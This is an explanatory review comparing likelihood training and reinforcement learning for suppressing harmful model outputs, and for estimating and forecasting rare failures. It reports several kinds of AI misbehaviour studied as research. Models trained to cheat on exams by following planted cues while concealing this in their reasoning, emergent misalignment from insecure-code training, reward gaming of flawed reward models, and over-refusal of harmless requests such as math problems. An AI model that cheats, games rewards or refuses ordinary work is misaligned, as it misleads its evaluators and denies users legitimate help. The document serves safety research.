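Likelihood training does better when its examples show the model how to respond to bad input. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one version each of two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, on dialogues in which someone answers hateful remarks with reasoned objections. They trained another version of each with RL, using a hate-speech classifier as the reward model. Then they gave all the versions 5,549 toxic prompts.

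The share of toxic replies from RedPajama fell from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with RL. For Falcon, it fell from 0.10 to 0.08 with both. When Perspective scored the prompt and reply together, fine-tuning had a slightly larger lead. RedPajama's share fell from 0.22 to 0.13 with fine-tuning and to 0.16 with RL. Perspective was not used in training, so neither method had the advantage of being scored by a model it was trained with. The differences between the methods are small, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would vary between runs.

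One pair of replies suggests that the toxicity score doesn't measure how good a reply is. Given a racist remark about people's appearance, the fine-tuned Falcon called it offensive and explained the harm, while the RL version praised the "remarkable piece of prose" and then rambled about brotherhood. Both replies scored as non-toxic. A hate-speech classifier rewards the policy for avoiding hateful words but doesn't provide examples of good answers, as the dialogues do. Similarly, a reward that only penalises insults could lead the support bot to give inoffensive but useless replies.

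*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared PPO and DPO on SafeRLHF, a set of preference data about safety. PPO's replies were safe 99.5% of the time and DPO's only 55.4%. Better training data raised DPO's rate to 95.8%, and an iterative version of DPO, which repeats the training with new samples, reached 99.9%. The models that judged safety were not the ones used in training, so PPO's lead didn't come from being trained against its own judge. The policy-gradient formula doesn't explain the lead either, since iterative DPO did as well without it. DPO caught up once its training included the policy's own samples, as it did in the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues.

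### Refusing harmful requests

Recent comparisons often concern reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL as ways to make two such models safer. The SFT data were collections of safe reasoning and answers, including STAR-1 and SafeChain. RL used only the prompts from STAR-1. The models wrote their own responses, and Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored them. The paper used two safety tests: AttaQ, which scores replies to hostile questions from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench, which measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses.

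| Training | DeepSeek 7B, AttaQ | DeepSeek 7B, AIR-Bench | Qwen3 8B, AttaQ | Qwen3 8B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL scores higher than SFT in every column, but the choice of examples for SFT matters far more than the choice between SFT and RL. On AttaQ, replacing SafeChain with STAR-1 raises the DeepSeek model's score by 0.39, and replacing SFT with RL adds another 0.02. The importance of examples could still be a practical argument for RL, which needs only prompts and so avoids the risk of imitating poor answers, though choosing a poor reward model becomes a risk instead. A developer who already has good examples gains less from RL.

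Examples that work well for one model may also work poorly for another. Training on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of IBM's Granite model by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because STAR-1's responses came from DeepSeek-R1, whose style suits the DeepSeek-derived model better. RL avoids that mismatch because each model learns from text it generated itself.

A reward model other than Skywork scored AttaQ, and GPT-4o decided which AIR-Bench replies were refusals. RL's lead was larger on AIR-Bench, where the measure was less like the training reward, so the lead probably didn't come from a close match between reward and test. The effect on other abilities was mixed. On graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek model's accuracy went from 49.2% to 47.5% with SFT on STAR-1 and to 49.7% with RL. Qwen3's went from 59.5% to 59.8% with SFT and to 58.3% with RL.

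A high refusal rate on harmful requests is easy to achieve if the model can refuse harmless ones too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed, using harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples meant to keep the model helpful. Before fine-tuning, the model failed to refuse 80% to 86% of harmful requests, depending on the test. Afterwards, it failed to refuse at most 1.4%, but it also refused 96% of school mathematics problems and 99% of questions about database queries.

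The model had learned to refuse the harmless wording around the harmful requests, such as "Can you help me". Replacing the 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones cut refusals of mathematics problems to 1%, but the model then failed to refuse between 2% and 8% of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This test closely matches what the training examples teach, and a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on it.

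RL can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *PolicyAlign* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless requests that look unsafe. The model originally complied with 94.4% of them. Compliance fell to 81.6% after SFT and slightly less, to 84.0%, after AlphaAlign, an RL method. The paper's own method, which doesn't use RL, kept compliance at 88.8%. In this method, the model learns from its own responses to prompts that include a written safety policy.

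### Cheating on cue

These experiments mostly measure models right after training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, also checked whether the fault came back. They first built "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers know exactly which fault to look for.

The first kind cheats on multiple-choice exam questions. It was trained on 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The cue might be a remark that a professor favours option E, or code that appears to mark E as correct. In the example responses, the model works through the problem, notices the cue, continues as if it had not, and then gives the cued answer. The researchers measured cheating on 200 new questions, each with and without a cue. The cheating rate is how often the model switches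 to the cued answer when the cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue.

To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 other questions with cues. SFT trained the model to imitate honest reasoning that ended in the right answer. GRPO sampled four responses to each question and gave each a reward of +1 for the right answer, −1 for the planted one and −0.2 for anything else. The researchers matched the two methods on the number of prompts and parameter updates, but not on compute, since only GRPO has to generate responses.

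They also introduced PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), a variant of GRPO that starts some samples partway through a bad response. Before training, the cheating model answers each question 50 times, and a program stores the answers that cheat. During RL, the program cuts a stored answer at a random point and gives the policy everything before the cut. The policy writes several endings, and the algorithm scores each against others with the same beginning. Only the new text earns reward or changes the parameters.

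For the support bot, a stored reply might begin "Only an idiot orders", and the policy would write the rest. Training then makes endings that recover more likely and endings that continue the insult less likely. Under ordinary GRPO, once the bot stops opening its replies this way, it gets no further training on how to recover from such an opening.

The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over three runs for each suppression method. "Accuracy" is the share of questions answered correctly without a cue.

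| Model | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, SFT and GRPO suppressed the cheating about equally well. Even the original model often followed the cues, and both methods brought cheating far below its rate. Gradient ascent on the cheating examples did much worse, leaving the rate at 44.7%. On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut cheating to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions that had cues.

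Plain GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B. GRPO learns only from differences between samples for the same prompt, and the cheating Qwen model answered just 9.7% of questions with cues correctly. At that rate, about two thirds of the groups of four would contain no right answer. Suppose a group has three planted answers and one other wrong answer. The average reward is −0.8, so the other wrong answer, at −0.2, is above average and GRPO makes it more likely. This may partly explain why accuracy fell to 25.1%. A short round of SFT before GRPO fixed the failure by producing some right answers for GRPO to reinforce, but accuracy was still lower than with SFT alone.

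PEARL had the best combination of low cheating and high accuracy on both models, but its starting points weren't its only difference from GRPO. It also drew up to twelve samples per question instead of four and discarded the other wrong answers instead of giving them −0.2. He and colleagues also tested a likelihood version, Prefix-SFT, which trains the model to continue the same kind of cut-off answers with a fixed sentence of regret and then an honest solution. It left cheating at 8.4% on GPT-OSS-20B, so training on bad beginnings wasn't enough by itself.

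The reward in this experiment was a rule that checked the final answer, not a learned reward model, and the test checked the final answer in the same way. This overlap is less of a concern than sharing a toxicity classifier, because the questions have known right answers. A model could still reason its way to the planted answer and then write the correct letter. The researchers checked for this on 30 questions and found that, among responses with correct final answers, the share whose reasoning pointed to the planted answer fell from 33% to 7% or less with every method.

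They then trained the suppressed models further. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, the cheating rate on GPT-OSS-20B was 35.5% for SFT, 36.3% for GRPO and 21.8% for PEARL. After 6,000 ordinary mathematics and coding examples instead, the rates were 11.1%, 12.4% and 4.1%. The suppression lasted about equally well with SFT and GRPO, and better with PEARL.

On Qwen3-4B, SFT withstood the 2,000 cheating examples better than PEARL did. Surprisingly, training the Qwen model on which GRPO had failed on ordinary mathematics and coding examples, which had nothing to do with cues, cut its cheating rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and brought its accuracy back up to 50.8%. A fault that is this easy to remove may be a poor substitute for one that a model picks up during years of development on far more data.

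### Misbehaviour without a cue

The second model organism misbehaves without a particular cue. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by recommending expired medicines to someone who is bored. On eight open-ended questions, 29.5% of this model's answers were misaligned, meaning GPT-4o-mini scored them below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values.

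With no cue to target, the researchers used 500 general questions with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. SFT trained the model to imitate those answers. GRPO sampled eight responses to each question and used GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reward, so here RL did have a general judge of text, the kind a company would need for insults. The researchers then retrained each model on the original 6,000 examples of insecure code for up to three passes, or 18,000 examples in total.

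| Training | Misaligned before retraining | Misaligned after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no suppression | 1.45% | 26.52% |
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56% | 12.54% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| GRPO alone | 0.25% | 3.22% |
| SFT, then PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% |
| PEARL alone | 0.13% | 0.12% |

The paper's main comparison uses GRPO with an SFT warm-up. Before retraining, its advantage over SFT is smaller than the variation between runs. After retraining, it produces less than half as many misaligned answers as SFT. GRPO without the warm-up did better both before and after retraining, so the warm-up seems to have made GRPO less effective here, although it was what made GRPO work on Qwen3-4B. This model had less need of a warm-up because, if it misbehaved 29.5% of the time on every question, a group of eight responses would almost never be all bad, and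 GRPO would usually have a good response to reinforce.

Each test used 800 responses, so the smallest figures, 0.25% and 0.13%, represent two misaligned responses and one. Results also vary between runs. GRPO with a warm-up averaged 3.15% over three runs, but He and colleagues also report 0.75% for it. The gap between SFT and GRPO alone is probably real, since 3.83% is about 31 responses, but the gap between GRPO alone and PEARL before retraining means little.

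Prefix-SFT at first suppressed the misbehaviour better than GRPO with a warm-up, but after retraining its misalignment rate was twice that of GRPO. The reversal was sharper on 48 further questions, where retraining raised the rate from 1.2% to 12.5% for Prefix-SFT, from 3.1% to 5.9% for GRPO with a warm-up, and from 1.6% to 2.0% for PEARL with a warm-up. A developer who tested the models only before retraining would have preferred Prefix-SFT to the other two. Prefix-SFT may have held up worse partly because its training examples all use the same sentence to recover, whereas PEARL's policy recovers in many different ways.

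Part of PEARL's durability came from drawing more samples. When GRPO alone drew 24 responses per question, as many as PEARL, its rate after retraining was 1.50%, down from 3.22% with fewer samples. PEARL's rate was 0.12%, so the starting points seem to matter as well.

GPT-4o-mini provided both the reward and the test score, the arrangement most likely to favor RL's results, so the researchers had three other models judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers that each judge rated misaligned before and after retraining. GRPO and PEARL both followed an SFT warm-up.

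| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.25% → 13.28% | 1.38% → 6.50% | 0.50% → 0.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.75% → 17.12% | 0.50% → 13.25% | 0.13% → 0.13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.05% → 13.28% | 2.88% → 9.52% | 0.12% → 0.25% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o-mini, so RL's advantage doesn't depend on using the same judge for training and testing, though its size varies with the judge. In Qwen3-30B's scores, GRPO lost most of its lead over SFT in retraining. PEARL also worked when the researchers trained it with either of two other reward models and still tested it with GPT-4o-mini. At most 0.25% of answers were misaligned.

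GRPO's advantage over likelihood training was smaller when He and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B. Both GRPO and the SFT variant SFT-Self kept misalignment at or below roughly 1% to 2%, even after 30,000 insecure-code examples. If SFT-Self trains on the model's own responses, as its name suggests, this is another case in which likelihood training on such responses performs about as well as reinforcement learning.

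In these results and the cheating experiment, RL's advantage is clearest when developers have a usable judge but can't write examples aimed at the fault. When training examples could show the model exactly what to do when a cue appeared, SFT did as well as plain GRPO on one model and far better on the other. The support bot's insults fall between these two cases, because the company can write polite replies to rude messages but can't foresee every message that might provoke an insult.

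Both faults were also common when suppression began, appearing in about 70% and 30% of the relevant answers. The bot insults only one rude customer in a hundred, so a group of eight samples would contain an insult less than 8% of the time. In the other groups, GRPO would have no insult to penalize.

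## What happens to outputs too rare to be sampled?

A policy gradient directly lowers a text's probability only when the policy writes that text during training. As insults become rarer, RL has fewer of them to learn from and becomes less effective at suppressing them.

### The sampling arithmetic

If a bad output has probability p, the chance that n independent samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

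| Rate of the bad output | Chance of at least one in 8 samples | Chance of at least one in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000008% | 0.01% |

GRPO turns the scores in each group into "advantages", which decide how far each sample's probability moves:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

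Suppose a judge gives insults −1 and every other reply 1. If one of eight replies in a group is an insult, the average score is 0.75, the insult has an advantage of −2.65 and the other replies each have an advantage of 0.38. If the group has no insult, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the policy. A graded reward model avoids exact ties, but the update then depends on small differences between acceptable replies.

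Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantage at −2.65 if the one bad reply is a threat with a score of −10. The company therefore can't make up for the rarity of threats by scoring them much lower, unless it drops this division.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, got tied scores when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight samples earned the same reward. Sampling more randomly and using groups of 16 cut this to about 3 in 16, but the model's decisions got no better. An output with a probability of one in a million would still almost never be sampled if the group size were doubled.

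Even when updates match their averages exactly, progress slows sharply as the insult becomes rarer. With a reward of −1 for an insult and 0 for anything else, the average gradient on the insult's logit is about −p, where p is the insult's probability. When p falls to a tenth of its value, the percentage by which each update reduces it also falls to about a tenth. If going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 updates, reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 more, and reaching one in a million takes over a million in total.

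Training can still make unsampled text less likely indirectly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that raising the probability of other texts must lower that of unsampled text, and that pushing down one text can also push down similar ones. Training against common, mild insults may therefore also reduce rare threats. It is less likely to help with a rare fault that resembles nothing common, such as giving a customer someone else's address.

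Deployment involves far more samples than training. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that users query language models billions of times a day. If one reply in a million is bad, a billion replies contain about 1,000 bad ones. A company whose bot sends a million replies a day would average one bad reply a day, with at least one on 63% of days. A training run of 100,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of never producing that fault.

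### Giving more weight to the worst outputs

Ordinary RL maximises the average score, which rare failures barely affect. The best-known version of risk-sensitive RL instead maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. With the support bot's original probabilities and scores, the overall average is 0.74, but the CVaR at 1% is −1.0 because the worst 1% of replies are all insults. The CVaR at 5% is −0.2 because the rest of the worst 5% are sarcastic replies, which score higher.

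A simple policy-gradient update for CVaR is

change in θ ∝ (R − η) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x) if R < η, and zero otherwise

where η is the score that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. At the 1% level, a batch of 1,000 samples contains about ten that count, and the algorithm ignores the other 990. Once insults have fallen to 1 in 10,000, only one in a hundred of the "worst 1%" is an insult, and the rest are sarcastic replies. The cut-off η is then sarcasm's own score of 0, so the update gives sarcastic replies no weight, and the algorithm needs about 10,000 samples to get a single useful one. Setting the level at 0.01% wouldn't help, because it makes insults no more common among the samples.

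Developers can also transform the reward, for example from r to r − exp(−r). This barely changes high scores but sharply lowers low ones, which widens the gap between the polite reply and the insult from 2 to about 4.4. The wider gap still has no direct effect until the policy produces an insult. Zhao and colleagues add that such changes usually make average performance worse, and that most research on CVaR has used small problems far simpler than writing text.

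### A second model that looks for bad text

Zhao and colleagues changed where the samples come from. In their method, RePULSe, a second model learns to write low-scoring replies while the main policy is training, and the algorithm lowers the policy's probability of those replies. The second model aims at the target distribution

σ(y | x) ∝ π_θ(y | x) × exp(−κ r(x, y))

where κ sets how strongly the target favours low scores. This has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign of the reward reversed. The factor π_θ keeps the search on bad replies that the policy might really write, so the target changes as the policy does.

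With the support bot's scores and κ = 15, insults make up about 97% of the target even when the policy insults only one customer in a million. If it insults only one in a billion, insults make up about 3% of the target, and most of the target is sarcasm. The method can therefore reach much rarer outputs than ordinary sampling, but a given κ still limits how rare they can be. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with κ between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the reward.

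The second model, q, only approximates the target, so the algorithm weights each of its samples in proportion to π_θ(y | x) × exp(−κ r(x, y)) / q(y | x). An insult gets little weight if q produces it often but the policy would almost never produce it. The researchers trained q with a loss based on forward KL divergence, which penalises it for missing any part of the target, so that it would find many kinds of bad output instead of repeating one.

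The combined update is

change in θ ∝ E_π[(R − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] − α × E_σ[∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

where E_π is an average over the policy's own samples, E_σ is an average over the target, and α sets the strength of the added term. Without that term, this is the ordinary policy gradient. The added term is gradient ascent on negative examples. RePULSe therefore combines the two approaches: a reward model identifies the bad text, and a likelihood-type loss suppresses it.

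The push from gradient ascent doesn't weaken as an insult becomes rarer, so each tenfold reduction in the insult's probability takes about the same number of updates, as long as q keeps producing insults. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent over the unlikelihood loss for this reason. They also tried an ordinary RL update on the bad samples, with those samples' average score as the baseline. This failed because it raised the probability of replies that were bad but not the worst.

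### How well RePULSe works

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a list of mostly swear words. Because each output was only two tokens long, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly, however small it was.

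Two standard RL methods, including PPO, cut this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. This is good evidence that a lack of bad samples limited RL. The resulting text was hardly useful, though. The test used no KL penalty, and typical completions included "member member".

The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some of them designed to provoke harmful replies.

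| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Maximum reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |

RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, one from the policy and one from q. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return (the reward minus the KL penalty) and the rate of bad outputs. In the smaller setting, this advantage appeared only where bad outputs were rarest. The advantage was larger when every method made the same number of policy updates.

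One of the alternatives was RePULSe with the policy itself in place of q. For a single prompt, this is mathematically equivalent to ordinary RL with a transformed reward, so RePULSe's advantage over it comes from having a separate model to find the bad text, not just from the extra penalty. PEARL starts some samples partway through a stored bad answer. This also makes useful samples more common, but the policy must have produced bad answers before training begins.

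RePULSe also seemed to resist attack better. An algorithm searched for ten tokens that would provoke a bad reply when added to a prompt, and it succeeded less often against RePULSe, though the test used only ten prompts.

The models were small, the replies short and the KL penalties fairly strong. With weaker penalties, training takes longer to settle, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary RL with twice as many policy updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake ordinary RL with enough computing power, but they haven't shown this. They also warn that if the original model rarely writes bad text, q may have little to learn from at the start. A company whose bot is already mostly safe is in this situation.

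In the larger tests, the same reward model was used to train the policy and to classify outputs as bad, so any insult it missed would be left out of both q and the final count. The tests also couldn't reliably measure very low rates. In the smaller setting, each trained model wrote 50,000 test replies, so a fault that occurs once in a million replies would usually not have appeared.

### Measuring a rate too low to count

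Developers who can't sample an output also can't easily tell whether they have suppressed it. If the bot sends 10,000 test replies without an insult, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that simple counting can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, since both almost always give a count of zero.

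OpenAI tests new models on realistic prompts by replaying old conversations and having the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and sometimes by a factor of about ten. Even if one model had answered all 1.3 million, a one-in-a-million fault would have appeared only about once.

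A small test can miss harmful replies that repeated sampling finds. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most probable reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

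An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could account for some of these. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply through error alone. Olmo's figure suggests that the judge's error rate on Olmo's replies was at most about 1 in 50,000, assuming that errors were equally likely on every request. Even at that rate, if a fault occurred once in a million replies, the judge would raise about 20 false alarms for every real case.

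To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference:

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ)

Here q is the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the support bot insults one customer in 10,000, and the unsafe version makes every insult 1,000 times as likely, so it insults one in ten. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 insults, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50/(1,000 × 500), or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original bot, the company would have only a 5% chance of seeing any insult. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

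For much rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often. RePULSe does something similar, but to suppress the output rather than to measure its probability. They tested the method on over 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, which checked whether certain tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, counting the training of the copy. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is imprecise but enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

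The method can fail without any visible sign. If the copy learns to write one kind of insult but rarely writes another, most estimates will leave out the second kind and be too low. The samples can still look consistent because they don't include the missing insults. Yang and colleagues penalise the copy for concentrating on a few outputs, but they acknowledge that this can't recover a kind of output that the training signal misses.

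Other methods published in 2026 break a rare event into less rare steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be the product of six steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start from random prompts, keep those with the worst replies, and vary them to find prompts with replies at least as bad. This needs no access to a model's internals, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with only 200 evaluations. But they measured excessively long and repetitive replies, and their prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often users would see such replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea within a single reply, by allocating more samples to the partial replies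 that look most informative about the rare event.

### Forecasting failures after release

All these rates depend heavily on the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance, approximately, of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question asked how to spread such beliefs "most potently", the chance was 19%.

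A company therefore needs to know how likely its worst prompts are to produce a bad reply, including prompts it hasn't seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by measuring the probability of a bad reply for each prompt in a small set. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, to predict how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Suppose only one prompt in n has a probability above Q(n). The method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold.

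Suppose the worst of 100 customer messages has a 1 in 10^9 chance of provoking an insult, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in messages, the forecast for the worst of 10,000 messages is 1 in 10^4, and for the worst of a million it is about 1 in 60. A bot that looks extremely safe on 1,000 messages could therefore insult some customers fairly readily once it handles a million.

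Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling whole replies took too much compute. A smaller test with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts.

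The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts and assumed that future prompts would resemble past ones. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, and a new kind of customer complaint would too.

Because harmful outputs are much more common on some prompts than on others, developers can also get around the sampling problem in training if they find prompts that produce them often. Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to the original question about xenophobia one time in a million, so GRPO would almost never sample one. With the reworded question, 81% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one. RL can then make those answers less likely, but the original question becomes safer only if the suppression carries over to it.

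## What happens when the reward model is slightly wrong?

Even when the policy produces bad replies often enough to learn from, RL can suppress them only if the reward model gives them low scores. People recognise sarcasm or an evasive answer fairly well, but a reward model learns to recognise them from a limited set of judgements and makes mistakes. A mistake that barely affects its accuracy on a test set can still determine what the policy writes, because RL trains the policy to write whatever scores highest.

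Suppose the support bot's reward model correctly scores an insult one point below polite and curt replies, but mistakenly scores sarcasm one point above them, perhaps because some annotators found it witty. The table shows the ideal policy at several values of β, the weight of the KL penalty. The last column gives the harm per 100 replies, counting each sarcastic reply as 1 and each insult as 100.

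| β | Insults | Sarcastic replies | Harm per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1 in 100 | 9% | 109 |
| 1 | 1 in 310 | 21% | 53 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,200 | 42% | 51 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 210,000 | 94% | 94 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 4.4 billion | over 99.9% | 100 |

Lowering β makes insults rarer and sarcasm more common, because the same factor, exp(r/β), scales the probability of both. Harm falls by half and then rises almost to its original level, while the average score from the reward model increases at every step. A company that counted only insults would miss the later rise in harm, because insults keep falling.

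### Where wrong scores come from

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues traced such failures to three causes: annotators who repeatedly make the same mistake, patterns that happen to correlate with good scores, and text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. They turned Sudoku into a writing task because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits of a grid and had to write the rest.

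To imitate careless annotation, the researchers trained a reward model on a million grids, half valid and half invalid, but labelled 500 of the invalid ones as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The reward model classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, yet it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. RL with this reward model quickly led the policy to end about 85% of its grids in 7. The average reward passed 0.8, but the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the same positive examples, including the 500 mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

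This is unusually direct evidence that RL can magnify an error that mostly has little effect in likelihood training. However, the test was harsh, because the models were tiny and the researchers chose the β that gave the highest reward, so the faulty score also influenced that choice.

A reward model can also learn a wrong rule from correct labels. In another Sudoku data set, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated digit among the last nine, so checking for repeats was almost enough to tell valid grids from invalid ones. Early in RL, 93% of the grids without such a repeat were still invalid, but their average reward was 0.98. This also happened with real annotations of Chinese-to-English translations. Experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error, and RL led the translation model to put ellipses in more than three quarters of its output. In another run, the model inserted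 "conduct" into sentences where the word made no sense.

Reward models are unreliable on text unlike their training data because they haven't been trained to score it. When every grid in the training data ended in 1, the reward model wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. Another reward model was trained only on summaries of at least seven tokens. After RL against it, over 90% of the summaries produced had two tokens or fewer, so they contained no false statements but hardly summarised anything.

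*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because this earned reward, and training eventually collapsed. A support bot could fail in a similar way. If polite replies in the training data often begin with an apology, the reward model may learn to reward apologies regardless of the rest of the reply.

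### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stops improving and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of them to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

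With RL, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve falls back to zero, where all the improvement is gone, at d = exp(a/b). That is e times as far from the start, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Larger reward models had roughly the same a and a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

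Random errors alone would not usually produce such a fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and the quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Quality then keeps improving, but only half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires either differently distributed noise or another kind of error. Consistently scoring sarcastic text too highly would be enough to cause one.

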